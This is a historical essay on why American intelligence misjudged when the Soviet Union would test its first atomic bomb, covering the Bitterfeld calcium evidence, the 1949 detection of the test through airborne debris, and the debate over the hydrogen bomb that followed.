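Uranium was the only Soviet shortage that the Americans could have made much worse. The Trust and the Alsos mission had left Kurchatov with almost no uranium in May 1945. If they had also secured the stocks at Oranienburg and Neustadt, the first Soviet test would probably have come in 1950 instead of 1949. But the German uranium reached Moscow before Stalin's crash programme began, so the Trust's purchases can hardly have delayed the test by more than a few months. The purchases may have done more to limit how many bombs the Soviet Union could build afterwards,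 which would have prolonged American superiority but not the monopoly.

Export controls delayed the first Soviet bomb by weeks or months at most. Taking Heisenberg and his colleagues away had no visible effect. The secrecy rules of 1946 did not delay the first bomb, though they may have protected later designs.

The Soviet Union spent most of the four years finding ore, purifying it, and building reactors and chemical plants in a country wrecked by the war. The United States, without anyone else's drawings, had needed less than three years from the start of full-scale work in late 1942 to its first test. The Soviet Union took a year longer even though it had the American drawings, the Smyth Report, German metallurgists and the knowledge that a bomb would work. This industrial work would have kept it from testing a bomb for about three years even if the United States had done nothing, through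 secrecy or otherwise, to prolong its lead.

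## Why American estimates of the Soviet bomb were wrong

In 1945 several American scientists predicted that the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build a bomb, and it took four. American intelligence began making formal estimates a year later and was less accurate, although it had much more information. From July 1948 its analysts gave mid-1953 as the most probable date of the first Soviet bomb, and they were still giving that date three weeks after the Soviet test.

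### The forecasts

Most of the forecasts appear in *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, or *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), an article by a CIA historian. From October 1946 the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), which wrote the CIA's estimates until late 1950, produced the official forecasts. After November 1947 ORE shared the work with a joint committee of the armed services, the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, under a CIA chairman.

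| Date | Forecaster | Forecast for a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | Three or four years |
| 11 June 1945 | The Franck Report, by seven Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago | Three or four years; eight to ten to draw level with the United States |
| September 1945 | 300 scientists at Los Alamos | "within a few years" |
| September 1945 | Robert Patterson, about to become secretary of war, passing on expert advice | "from four to twenty years" |
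| November 1945 | Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate in chemistry | Three years |
| November 1945 | Groves | Fifteen to twenty years, possibly forty to fifty |
| Early 1946 | Harrison Brown, a Manhattan Project chemist | Perhaps another three years |
| 31 October 1946 | ORE | "at some time between 1950 and 1953" |
| 1 June 1947 | Atomic analysts of the CIA's predecessor | January 1950 as "the absolute lower limit" |
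| 15 December 1947 | CIA | "doubtful" before 1953, "almost certain" not before 1951 |
| June 1948 | Groves | At least ten years, even with all the American blueprints |
| 6 July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 "remotely possible", mid-1953 "most probable" |
| 23 July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 |
| 1 July 1949 | The joint committee | Mid-1950 earliest, mid-1953 most probable |
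| 24 August 1949 | CIA | The same |
| **29 August 1949** | | **The Soviet Union tests a bomb** |
| 20 September 1949 | ORE | Mid-1953 most probable |

All the scientists who named a number of years predicted the Soviet bomb slightly too early. According to OSTI, Bush and Conant allowed four years, which ran out in September 1948. The Franck Report's four years ran out two months before the Soviet test. Many of these scientists had worked with Soviet physicists in European laboratories before the war and thought highly of them. They also saw that the bombing of Hiroshima had revealed the most valuable fact about the bomb, that it worked. The Los Alamos group warned against using the American project as a guide to how long the Soviet one would take.

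Houghton thinks the scientists lost their influence because so many were campaigning for international control. Officials had some reason to be suspicious, since anyone who wants a treaty has a motive to say that the monopoly will be short. Groves had the opposite motive. The scientists were right, but they had very little evidence about the Soviet project, and their estimate of a few years also helped their case for a treaty.

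Groves got his long forecast partly from American industry. In May 1945 he asked G. W. Read of DuPont, the company that had built Hanford, how long the Soviets would take to build a similar plant. Read told him they would not "live long enough to build one of these things". On 1 June a government committee asked the heads of the main contractors the same question. Walter Carpenter of DuPont said a plant like Hanford would take at least four or five years, if the Soviets already had the basic plans. George Bucher of Westinghouse thought an electromagnetic enrichment plant would take at least three years to become fully operational, even with captured Germans to help. James Rafferty of Union Carbide said a gaseous diffusion plant would take ten years, or at least three if spies supplied the design.

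These answers do not support an estimate of twenty years. The contractors thought the Soviets could build a plant in three to five years, or somewhat longer, if they had the designs, and Soviet spies were supplying designs at the time. Groves seems to have remembered the contempt for Soviet workmanship better than the time estimates. He told the Senate that the Soviet system would never produce men with the courage to make the necessary mistakes.

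Truman thus received widely differing estimates. In *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Stimson (1945) had told him in April that no other country could catch up for "some years" but that the American position would not last indefinitely. Patterson passed on a range of four to twenty years in *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs*, which was too wide for Truman to judge whether to hurry. Patterson sensibly took the twenty years as an upper limit and argued that since the monopoly would certainly end, policy should aim at what came after it.

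### How large the error was

This table compares the official estimates with the time actually left. The central date is the middle of ORE's range for the 1946 estimate, the start of 1953 for the December 1947 estimate, and the "most probable" date for later estimates.

| Date of estimate | Months until the test | Months to the earliest date given | Months to the central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 34 | 38 | 62 |
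| 15 December 1947 | 20 | 36 | 60 |
| 6 July 1948 | 14 | 24 | 60 |
| 1 July 1949 | 2 | 12 | 48 |

In July 1948 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in 60 months, but the Soviets tested one in 14. Even the earliest date in the estimate, which the analysts thought only remotely possible, was ten months too late.

The first estimate, in October 1946, was the best. ORE had almost no evidence, so it gave a four-year range without favouring any part of it, and the earliest date in that range was only four months too late. Over the next two years its analysts learned a good deal and used it to put more and more weight on 1953. Steury observes that their forecasts became more precise and less accurate. In July 1948, twenty months after the first estimate, they still thought the bomb was about five years away.

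The size of the error depends on the starting date. Willard Machle, the head of scientific intelligence at the CIA, wrote after the test that the Soviets had needed half the estimated time. That is right counting from 1945, but counting from July 1948, they needed less than a quarter of the estimated time. Rear Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, compared the test with the estimate's earliest date and called the error one of a few months. An official making plans in July 1948 needed to know how much time remained, and by that measure the estimate was very bad.

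### How the analysts arrived at their dates

The CIA's atomic analysts came from Groves's wartime staff. One of them, Lowenhaupt, describes in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* a method they learned from army engineers. They worked out the shortest time a job could take, then judged how far it would slip. This is why the later estimates have two dates.

The analysts based their earliest date for a Soviet bomb on the pace of the American project. In June 1947 they believed that the Soviets had enough uranium metal for one small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans had started in Chicago in December 1942. The Americans had gone from that reactor to their first test in 31 months, so the analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and reported January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit".

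The American timetable predicted the Soviet test surprisingly well when counted from the right date. Kurchatov's first reactor started on Christmas Day 1946, five months before the analysts thought the Soviets had got that far. Adding the timetable's thirty-one months gives late July 1949, about a month before the test. Steury reasonably objects that American experience was not a valid timetable for the Soviets, who had spies, the Smyth Report, German specialists and the certainty that a bomb would work. The match was partly luck, because Soviet advantages and Soviet accidents happened to cancel out. Still, the analysts' earliest date was wrong mostly because they did not know about one reactor in Moscow. By 1948 they thought it had started in the second half of 1947, and they moved the earliest date to mid-1950.

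Most of the error lay in the other three years, the delay that analysts expected from mid-1950 to mid-1953. They had several reasons for expecting it, mainly the Soviet shortage of uranium. The ore that the United States got from the Congo could contain 50 percent uranium or more, while Soviet ore often had only 1 or 2 percent. In June 1947 the analysts credited the Soviet Union with 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons in reserve. They thought this shortage cancelled out whatever the Soviets had gained from German scientists. British intelligence also based its date of January 1951 mainly on uranium.

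However, by the analysts' own figures, a shortage of ore could not have delayed the first bomb. The 514 tons of oxide would yield about 435 tons of metal. According to the American planning figures that Lowenhaupt gives, a Hanford-type reactor needed about 100 tons to start, and each ton of fuel produced 200 to 400 grams of plutonium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, which would take 15 to 30 tons of fuel. Even if the American estimate of their stock was right, the Soviets had enough uranium to start a reactor and make a bomb. Scarce ore could limit how many bombs they built later, but it was a poor reason to expect the first one as late as 1953.

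The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the July memorandum to Truman, shows the same confusion. By then the analysts had concluded that their earlier figures for Soviet uranium were too low. They raised their forecast of the Soviet stockpile in 1955 to a maximum of 20 bombs if the first came in 1953, or 50 if it came in 1950, but they did not predict an earlier date for the first bomb. If a shortage of ore had determined that date, the higher uranium estimate should have led them to predict an earlier one.

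The same memorandum reported to Truman that in the summer of 1947 the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress. This was probably true, and Stalin had good reason to be concerned, since his government had ordered a bomb for January 1948 and was not going to get it. But the report was misleading, because the Soviet programme was still far ahead of the American forecast despite being far behind its own schedule.

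Steury thinks that in 1947 and 1948 faith in export controls also led analysts to predict a later date for the Soviet bomb. In March 1948 they judged that shortages of laboratory equipment were holding up Soviet atomic plants. They were relying on controls that still had large gaps.

The analysts also tended to judge the whole programme by the least advanced part they could see. If there was metal for only one experimental reactor, they assumed that everything else was at the same stage. But the parts of the Soviet programme advanced at different rates, as those of the Manhattan Project had. Khariton's weapons laboratory was at work before Kurchatov had a reactor. In a note on the July 1949 estimate, the State Department official R. Gordon Arneson mentioned evidence that the Soviets had finished a chemical plant for extracting plutonium. He suggested that either the analysts had misread the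 evidence or the Soviets had built the plant before they had anything to put through it, as the Americans had done during the war. He did not suggest that the Soviets might already have plutonium to extract, although they had been running a production reactor for a year.

Arneson was more impressed by proof of a large Soviet effort to make heavy water. If the Soviets used only heavy-water reactors, he wrote, they could not have enough plutonium before mid-1951. Kurchatov had in fact chosen graphite. Arneson did not rule out that the Soviets had graphite pure enough for a reactor, but he had not heard even poor-quality rumours of it.

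A low opinion of Soviet science and industry lay behind all this. Herbert York, a physicist who worked on American weapons, recalled a joke that the Soviets could not smuggle atomic bombs into American cities in suitcases because they had not yet perfected the suitcase. According to Houghton, Truman doubted that "those Asiatics" would ever build a bomb. In November 1947 Hanson Baldwin, the military editor of the New York Times, reported that government experts had become more relaxed since 1945. He cited the low productivity of Soviet workers and a shortage of machine tools.

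Bush and Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the Alsos mission, thought that dictatorships were bad at science. The Nazis had driven out their best physicists and failed to build a bomb. The Soviet government had arrested its leading geneticist, Nikolai Vavilov, who died in prison, and had put the crank Trofim Lysenko in charge of genetics. By 1949 American physicists feared that Soviet physics was about to suffer the same fate. The theory was right about Soviet genetics, but it was a poor guide to a weapons project whose managers could requisition factories and whose physicists were copying a design known to work. In 1944 Bush had estimated that the Soviets would need three or four years to build a bomb, but in a book published in 1949 he wrote that opinion now favoured a longer time.

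It is difficult to tell how much these attitudes affected the official dates. The analysts wrote about ore and equipment, and they knew that competent Germans were working for the Soviets. But a reader with a low opinion of Soviet engineers had no reason to ask why the most probable date was three years later than the earliest one.

### The calcium from Bitterfeld

The best evidence against the late date came from a chemical works in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 an engineer from the former I. G. Farben plant at Bitterfeld told the Americans in Berlin that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. Trucks took the calcium to Berlin every afternoon for shipment to the Soviet Union. The engineer thought it was for slowing neutrons. Lowenhaupt and his colleagues realized it was for making uranium metal, because the Auer company had used calcium to turn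 uranium oxide into metal during the war, and intercepted letters showed that Riehl's team from Auer was now working for the Soviets.

By mid-January 1947 other sources had confirmed the report and established that the full order was for 30 tons of calcium a month, distilled to remove impurities. American companies made 3 to 5 tons a year for all purposes other than atomic energy. The Americans and the British then looked hard for a non-nuclear explanation. During the war Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons a month of less pure calcium for radio tubes, and some 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings. German industry had never used distilled calcium on anything like this scale. Frank Spedding, the American expert on uranium metal, said that calcium used to make reactor fuel had to be distilled, mainly to remove boron.

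The British and Americans also learned where the calcium was going. Adolf Krebs, a German physicist whom the Soviets had taken to Elektrostal for a job interview and then allowed to go home, fled to the West and reported that Riehl was producing uranium there. An informant at Bitterfeld supplied shipping papers for three railway wagons of calcium that left for Elektrostal on 26 July 1947. Spedding's laboratory received samples of the calcium, and by the end of the year he had found them pure enough for atomic work. A British agent inside the plant was soon sending monthly figures for each box shipped. By 1948, Lowenhaupt writes, the British and Americans knew as much about the calcium operation as the Russians did.

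The analysts calculated that this much calcium could produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. At that rate, the uranium the Americans thought the Soviets had would last a little over three years. Either the Soviets were building far more capacity than they could use, or they had more uranium than the Americans estimated.

In their June 1947 report, the analysts wrote that the calcium pointed to two plutonium reactors, each about as large as one at Hanford, but that the estimated ore reserves could not support a project of this size. They concluded that the programme was going badly. Lowenhaupt later called this hubris. He found it remarkable that nobody had considered whether the Soviets knew what they were doing and the ore estimate was too low.

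The calcium and ore estimates continued to conflict. By mid-1949 the Soviets had received 680 tons of distilled calcium, enough for 1,500 tons of uranium metal, but the ore estimate was probably 850 tons and at most 1,320. The analysts settled the matter by assuming one large reactor instead of two.

American analysts also missed a clue to the type of reactor in the Soviet requirements for calcium. Heavy-water reactors tolerate more impurities than graphite ones, so a buyer who insists on very pure calcium is probably planning to use graphite. Lowenhaupt found it odd in retrospect that nobody drew this conclusion. He suspected that the Americans assumed the Soviets would do as they did and use their purest uranium in both kinds of reactor. A change in the Soviet specifications was an even better clue. The specifications of November 1946 were based on theory, while those of February 1947 were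 more realistic. The analysts thought the Soviets had been experimenting with a small model of a reactor, but Kurchatov's reactor had started up between those dates.

The estimators discounted the calcium, but their colleagues took it seriously enough to plan sabotage. In the spring of 1948 Eric Welsh, the head of British atomic intelligence, suggested adding boron to it so that uranium made with it would absorb neutrons and stop a reactor. The Americans provided boron enriched to nearly 90 percent in the neutron-absorbing isotope, compared with 20 percent in nature, so that the amount needed would be small enough to escape routine tests. Then the plant stopped distilling calcium for a year, and the agent became afraid of being caught and refused to add enough boron. The unused boron went back to America after the Soviet test.

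The calcium was evidence of the Soviet programme's scale, not of the test date. If anything, it exaggerated the early programme, since the first Soviet production reactor was rated at only 100 megawatts, less than half the power of one at Hanford. But it was strong evidence that a shortage of uranium was not holding the Soviets back. Analysts who believed it would have lost their main reason for adding three years to the earliest date, and a forecast close to January 1950 would have been only a few months off.

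### The post-mortems

Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents on the test, writes that ORE failed to consider the calcium evidence. The June 1947 report shows that the atomic analysts did consider it and overruled it, which is harder to excuse. Steury suggests they did so because they were scientists, used to hard data and uncomfortable with information from secret sources. This explanation does not fit the case very well, because the calcium evidence included shipping papers, samples and laboratory results. The ore figures came from prewar surveys of a country that had hardly looked for uranium, but they looked scientific because they appeared in geological publications.

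Pavel Sudoplatov, a Soviet intelligence chief, later suggested that Soviet deception had misled the West about the ore. Steury, who takes much of his account of the uranium question from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Charles Ziegler, rejects this. The prewar surveys are enough to explain the mistake. Lowenhaupt's "hubris" is closer to the truth, but it leaves out that the analysts had helped to build the barriers they believed in. Their old chief had spent two years buying up the world's uranium, and their own office had put vacuum pumps on a list of forbidden exports. Admitting that the Soviets had plenty of uranium would have meant admitting that these efforts had failed.

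In a memorandum to Hillenkoetter on 29 September 1949, six days after Truman announced the Soviet test, Machle described an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence". Steury thinks he meant the ore estimates, which would make it a failure of analysis. Houghton, who describes the whole memorandum, stresses its complaints about organisation. Machle wrote that other agencies refused to accept the CIA's authority, that its spies did not collect what the scientists needed, and that excessive secrecy kept useful reports from the analysts. He had run his office since January, so he had a motive to blame people outside it. Better collection might have found Kurchatov's reactor, but it could hardly have improved on the information from Bitterfeld, which the analysts had and did not use.

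Atomic intelligence was poorly organised. In August 1946 the CIA's predecessor asked to take over Groves's small intelligence staff, but Truman put off the decision until the new Atomic Energy Commission was complete. The staff was transferred in the spring of 1947 under a compromise that let the commission keep the staff's information on uranium deposits. The commission thus held part of the evidence behind the most important assumption in the estimates, and by the end of the year it was failing to send the CIA intelligence that the CIA had requested. Wallace Brode, an able chemist who ran the CIA's scientific branch, gave up and resigned in October 1948.

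Steury adds that ORE wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 and devoted none of them to the Soviet bomb. It concentrated on Berlin, Italy and whether Stalin wanted war, on which it was largely right. The figure exaggerates the neglect, because the joint committee was producing regular reports on the Soviet project from the end of 1947. All of those reports contained the same mistake. The State Department, the army, the air force and the Atomic Energy Commission had all approved the estimate of July 1948, so this was not just a failure of one weak office, although the CIA's critics emphasized it when ORE was abolished in 1950.

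ORE's last repetition of its mid-1953 estimate looks like a failure of organisation. The CIA's *Report of Surveillance* had already put an atomic explosion in Asia first among the possible causes of the unusual radioactivity, and by 14 September nearly all the experts studying the data were convinced that this was the cause. ORE still issued its memorandum on the 20th, evidently unaware of what others in the government knew.

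Gordin complains that forecasters seldom said what they were predicting. This is true of many forecasts from 1945, but ORE clearly meant a first bomb. His contrast between the physicists, who expected the Soviets to catch up soon, and the engineers, who expected a long wait, is more useful. The engineers were right that building the industry was the hard part, but this made them too confident that it would take a long time.

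### The case for the analysts

In its first estimate, ORE warned that any attempt to look ten years ahead was "at best educated guesswork", and the CIA told Truman in July 1948 that it could not determine the exact state of the Soviet project. Soviet security was extremely tight. From 1948 the analysts also gave mid-1950 as a possible date for the first Soviet bomb, so a careful reader knew that the monopoly might have only two years left. Houghton's statement that the consensus put the earliest probable date in 1953 is a little unfair to the analysts.

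Hillenkoetter relied on the earlier date when he appeared before the congressional atomic committee on 17 October 1949. He said, "I don't think we were taken by surprise." McMahon, the committee's chairman, then read out the estimates, which gave 1953 as the most probable date. Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Representative Chester Holifield defended the CIA and said that nobody could order intelligence from Russia like groceries.

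Holifield was right that exact knowledge was too much to expect. But the analysts had called mid-1950 only "remotely possible", so Hillenkoetter could not fairly present it as their forecast. Their caveats also changed little from one report to the next. These warned that the whole estimate was guesswork but did not identify which assumption was weak, although the analysts knew of one. They could have told Truman that the date depended on an ore estimate which the calcium shipments contradicted, but their July 1948 memorandum did not mention the calcium.

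### Which policies relied on the late date

The American negotiators of 1946 relied on Groves rather than the CIA. ORE issued its first estimate four months after Baruch had presented his plan, and the talks had reached a stalemate by the time its analysts settled on mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb. Groves's estimate of twenty years probably did more harm than all the later official estimates, because he gave it while the government was still deciding what to offer.

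The clearest case of a policy that relied on a late date for the Soviet bomb is the January 1948 report of the President's Air Policy Commission, five private citizens led by the lawyer Thomas Finletter. The commission considered it safe to assume that the American monopoly would last until the end of 1952, according to *Great Lift in U.S. Air Power Urged*, a press account of the report in Papers Past. It therefore set 1 January 1953, which it called A-day, as the deadline for having an air force able to deal with an atomic attack, Time reported.

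The commission expected the monopoly to end more than three years later than it did, but its A-day was a sensible target. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. The commissioners had treated the end of the monopoly and the start of a serious threat to American cities as nearly the same event, and their date turned out to be about right for the threat. Despite the late date, they called the existing air force inadequate and asked for large increases.

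Military planners also used the joint committee's estimates. Arneson wrote that these users prioritized safety, so the committee assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly. The planners thus received a forecast that dated the Soviet bomb far too late, and they believed the forecast was cautious.

Fortunately, the Air Force was flying regular patrols to detect atomic tests by the spring of 1949, a year before the earliest date officially forecast for a Soviet bomb. Strauss and others had pressed for the detection system because they did not want to depend on the forecasts.

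Predicting a late date for the Soviet bomb may have done the most damage to American intelligence work. Houghton describes a vicious circle in which poor intelligence led to distant predicted dates, which removed the urgency of improving the intelligence. Baldwin saw the risk in 1947, when he wrote that the loss of urgency might allow more mature decisions or might breed complacency.

After the test, the forecasts rose sharply. In April 1950 the CIA tentatively estimated, in a paper published by the National Security Archive, that the Soviet Union would have 100 atomic bombs during 1953. In July 1948 it had put the maximum at 50 in 1955, even if the Soviets built their first bomb in 1950. The test showed that they could build one bomb about a year earlier than that, but not that they could build twice as many bombs two years sooner, so much of the change must have come from analysts losing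 confidence in their old assumptions.

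## How the Soviet test was detected and what the United States did next

The American government learned of the Soviet bomb because it had built a system for detecting atomic explosions at a time when its analysts expected no Soviet test for years. In September 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg, then head of the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's predecessor, asked Groves which instruments could detect a foreign test. Groves took until the end of December to reply that detection was feasible but the instruments and procedures needed development.

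On 14 March 1947, Vandenberg asked for a committee on detecting foreign nuclear tests. Lewis Strauss, who usually gets the credit for the detection effort that followed, wrote to his fellow atomic energy commissioners that April that continuous monitoring of the upper atmosphere was perhaps the only way to discover a foreign test. An insiders' history at the National Security Archive leaves open whether Strauss had prompted Vandenberg's request.

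The committee reported in June. *Long Range Detection of Atomic Explosions* (Central Intelligence Group, 1947) sets out its plan to locate large explosions by sound and earth tremors, then collect debris from air or water and analyse it to determine whether an explosion was atomic. The full network would take about two years. The committee wanted sampling flights to begin at once, because nobody could recognise bomb debris without knowing the normal radioactivity of the air.

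Lilienthal replied that two years was unacceptable, and Strauss took the matter to Forrestal. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, Forrestal could not believe that nobody was keeping watch. Strauss warned him that if the armed services would not do it, the commission would have to ask Congress for aircraft, and Congress would then find out about the lapse. On 16 September 1947 Eisenhower, the army's chief of staff, made the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world, but his order came without money or a priority.

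### The trials of 1948

Some of the best-qualified scientists thought the system would not work. In December 1947 a panel under Oppenheimer expressed "grave doubts" that suitable techniques existed even potentially. Oppenheimer thought that seismographs might detect a test, but that the debris from an explosion high in the air would be too fine to collect a thousand miles away. Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of Tracerlab, a small Boston maker of radiation instruments, spent most of a night in March 1948 on this objection. He calculated that the vaporised bomb would condense as it cooled, forming particles large enough for a filter to catch.

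The Sandstone tests that spring gave the Air Force three explosions to practise on. The U.S. Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam Vol 1* (1948) compares the methods:

| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sound detectors | Maximum range of 1,000 to 1,700 miles | Nobody understood how sound travels in the upper air well enough to judge reliability |
| Seismographs | Signals within 500 miles | They could not detect a distant air burst, or tell an underground one from an earthquake |
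| Radiation counters on the ground | Maximum range of about 600 miles | Little debris reaches the ground farther away |
| Paper filters on aircraft | Debris from all three explosions at great distances | The aircraft has to meet the cloud |
| Rainwater | Fairly large samples of debris | The cloud and the rain have to pass over the station together |

The trials overturned Oppenheimer's ranking by showing that collecting debris was the most sensitive method. It was also the only one that could prove an explosion was atomic. Arguments over money continued. AFOAT-1, the Air Force office that ran the system, wanted $30 million for research and development in its first full year. The Research and Development Board, which controlled military research budgets, had the request cut to $12 million and then to $6 million.

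By April 1949 the interim network was working. About 1,300 people ran its flights between Alaska and Japan and from Alaska to the North Pole. The committee's two-year estimate had been about right, and the network was ready only four months before the Soviet test. If Eisenhower had issued his order in the spring of 1948, the United States might well have missed the test.

### Alert number 112

On 3 September 1949 a B-29 weather aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska at 18,000 feet. Its crew had to change a sheet of filter paper every three hours but did not know why. Technicians in Alaska measured 85 counts of radioactivity a minute on one sheet and 153 on another. The Air Force had recently lowered its alarm level from 100 counts to 50. This was the system's 112th alert, and, according to Burr, natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111.

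Over the Labor Day weekend the staff measured the filters repeatedly to track how fast their radioactivity declined. The decline looked more and more like that of fresh fission products. The Air Force sent up more aircraft, and by 16 September, 92 special flights between Guam, the North Pole and the British Isles had collected more than 500 radioactive samples. Of these, 167 exceeded 1,000 counts a minute.

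There were still possible explanations other than a bomb test. On 9 September the CIA's *Report of Surveillance* mentioned a volcano that had been active north of Japan a week earlier. It also suggested that gases from Hanford might have drifted west and blown back, or that there had been an accident at a Soviet atomic plant.

Chemistry could distinguish between these possibilities. A bomb creates many radioactive isotopes in an instant and in known proportions, and each isotope then decays at its own rate. Suppose that the ratio of two isotopes is R₀ at the explosion and R when a chemist measures it. The age of the sample is then

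t = ln(R₀/R) / (λ₁ − λ₂),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the decay rates of the faster and the slower isotope. Half of any barium-140 decays in about 13 days and half of any zirconium-95 in about 64, so ten days after an explosion the ratio of barium to zirconium has fallen by roughly a third. Different pairs of isotopes from a bomb should all give the same date. A reactor makes its isotopes over weeks or months, so the dates from its waste disagree, and a volcano produces no fresh fission products at all.

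Tracerlab's chemists in California dissolved the filters, separated the elements and got matching dates. They also found neptunium-239, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. To interpret this finding, they needed a comparison sample, which Los Alamos made by irradiating material over the weekend of 10 September. The chemists concluded that the device had contained a large amount of ordinary uranium, and the Air Force identified it as a plutonium bomb with a uranium tamper, like the Nagasaki bomb.

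The Navy had independent evidence from rainwater. Its scientists collected rain from clean aluminium roofs in Washington and on Kodiak Island, Alaska, in tanks, and added a chemical that made the radioactive particles settle. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, recall that the best Kodiak samples gave tens of thousands of counts a minute, while a filter the Air Force sent them gave only a few. They write that a rainwater network would have cost $80,000, when the Air Force was asking for $32 million for its flights. They had an interest in the comparison, and their method depended on the weather. But a radiation detector at Kodiak did respond to rain within days of the first filter, so the cheaper system would probably have detected the test by itself.

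British aircraft supplied a third set of samples. With Truman's permission, American officials told the British that the cloud was about to pass north of Scotland, and the British sent up special flights. The next routine British flight was not due until 14 September and might have missed important evidence.

Bush chaired a panel, which included Oppenheimer, to review the evidence. It found the alternative explanations technically unlikely and concluded that the evidence was consistent with the explosion of a bomb like the first American one.

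The Research and Development Board nearly closed the detection system down. On 12 September a panel it had appointed in the spring recommended a budget $1.7 million below what AFOAT-1 had already committed. Four days later the board ordered a stop to further spending, and its chairman had to be persuaded to reverse the order while the analysis of the Soviet debris was under way. The official forecast that the Soviets would have a bomb in mid-1953 had made the system seem less urgent, although it had not prevented its construction.

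### What the evidence could show

By 22 September the American government knew that the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb in the last days of August. *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* says Tracerlab's estimate of the time of the explosion was off by only an hour. That was presumably its central estimate, because the Air Force's report gave a range of 27 to 30 August. Los Alamos said only that most of the radioactivity was probably a month old or less.

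Weather records showed that the debris had come from Asia but not exactly where. The sound and earthquake stations seemed to have recorded nothing. Later, when analysts knew what to look for, they found faint signals in the records of two sound stations, although the budget committee had dismissed sound detection as hopeless at long range. These signals provided information that the debris could not: the test's location at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, its time and its force of about 20 kilotons.

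No filter could show how many more bombs the Soviet Union had, how much plutonium it was making, or whether it could put a bomb in an aircraft. American policy over the next few years depended mostly on those questions, and the government still had only estimates of the answers.

Detection was nevertheless among the best uses the United States made of its monopoly. It needed no Soviet consent and was worth having whichever forecast was right. The Soviet government wanted to keep the test secret to avoid speeding up American weapons work, and it did not test again until September 1951. Without the filters and rain tanks, American officials might have planned for two more years as if they still had a monopoly.

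### The announcement

About ten days before the announcement, Truman's advisers told him the scientists were sure of the Soviet test. The armed services wanted to announce it immediately. According to notes by his aide George Elsey, which accompany Truman's *Statement by the President* (1949), Truman waited because he wanted to be certain himself. He also knew Britain was about to devalue the pound and thought two shocks together would be too much.

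According to the insiders' history, officials were discussing a further postponement on 23 September when someone telephoned to warn that a rumour of the test was about to become public. But Elsey's notes, written that day, record simply that the cabinet agreed on a release at eleven o'clock. A leak may have settled the timing, but a State Department memorandum at the National Security Archive shows that diplomats had guidance ready to send out at that hour.

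In *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949), Truman referred to "an atomic explosion" rather than a bomb. He said that the government had always taken this development into account and that it showed the need for international control. Secretary of State Acheson told reporters that the news should surprise nobody and that he was assuming the Russians had a weapon, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *American Policy* (1949). But in January 1953, a few days after leaving office, Truman told an interviewer that he still doubted the Soviets had a working bomb.

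History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* reports that the Soviet news agency Tass attributed the blast to large-scale construction work and recalled Molotov's 1947 claim about the atomic secret. The American government hid its detection methods from its own public for years, but Moscow learned them from spies at the British Embassy.

### The American response

The first American response, an expansion of bomb production, was already being planned before the Soviet test. In July 1949 the armed services were preparing to ask for a large increase in the production of fissile material and bombs. In *President Truman to the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council (Souers)*, Truman put the cost at $300 million or more for new plants, to be completed by 1 January 1956, and about $60 million a year to run them. He asked a committee of Acheson, Lilienthal and Louis Johnson,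 the secretary of defense, whether the country needed the expansion, whether cuts elsewhere in defence could pay for it, and how such a visible step would affect foreign relations. He approved the expansion in October. The test presumably settled his doubts, but the Joint Chiefs had been working on the new production targets since at least April.

The hydrogen bomb was a more direct result of the test. It uses an atomic bomb to make hydrogen nuclei fuse, and its power has no obvious upper limit. The physicist Edward Teller had been calling for one for years, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, neither Truman nor the Joint Chiefs had heard of it until October 1949. According to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, an all-out effort to build it was the one radical proposal after the test, and most of the others extended existing work, such as finding more ore and fitting bombs to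 more kinds of aircraft and missile.

In its report of 30 October, the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientific advisers chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. Six members thought the United States should never build the weapon, while the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join in renouncing it. The majority believed that American nuclear technology was far enough ahead to risk the Soviet Union not showing the same restraint. The commissioners were also divided, and Lilienthal (1949) sent Truman their views in *Development of a "Super" Bomb*. Senator McMahon and others pressed hard for the bomb, and on 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

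Nobody yet knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. Early in 1951, Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design, in which X-rays from an atomic explosion compress the hydrogen fuel. The United States tested the design in November 1952. The explosion yielded 10.4 megatons, nearly a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet test of August 1953 used some hydrogen fuel but yielded only 400 kilotons, less than some American atomic bombs of the time. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb based on the Teller-Ulam principle in November 1955.

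These dates partly support the advisers. Without a hydrogen bomb, the United States would not have been in serious danger in 1953. By the end of 1955 its position would have been much less comfortable, unless American restraint had slowed the Soviet effort. That seems doubtful, because Soviet physicists were working on a hydrogen bomb before Truman's announcement.

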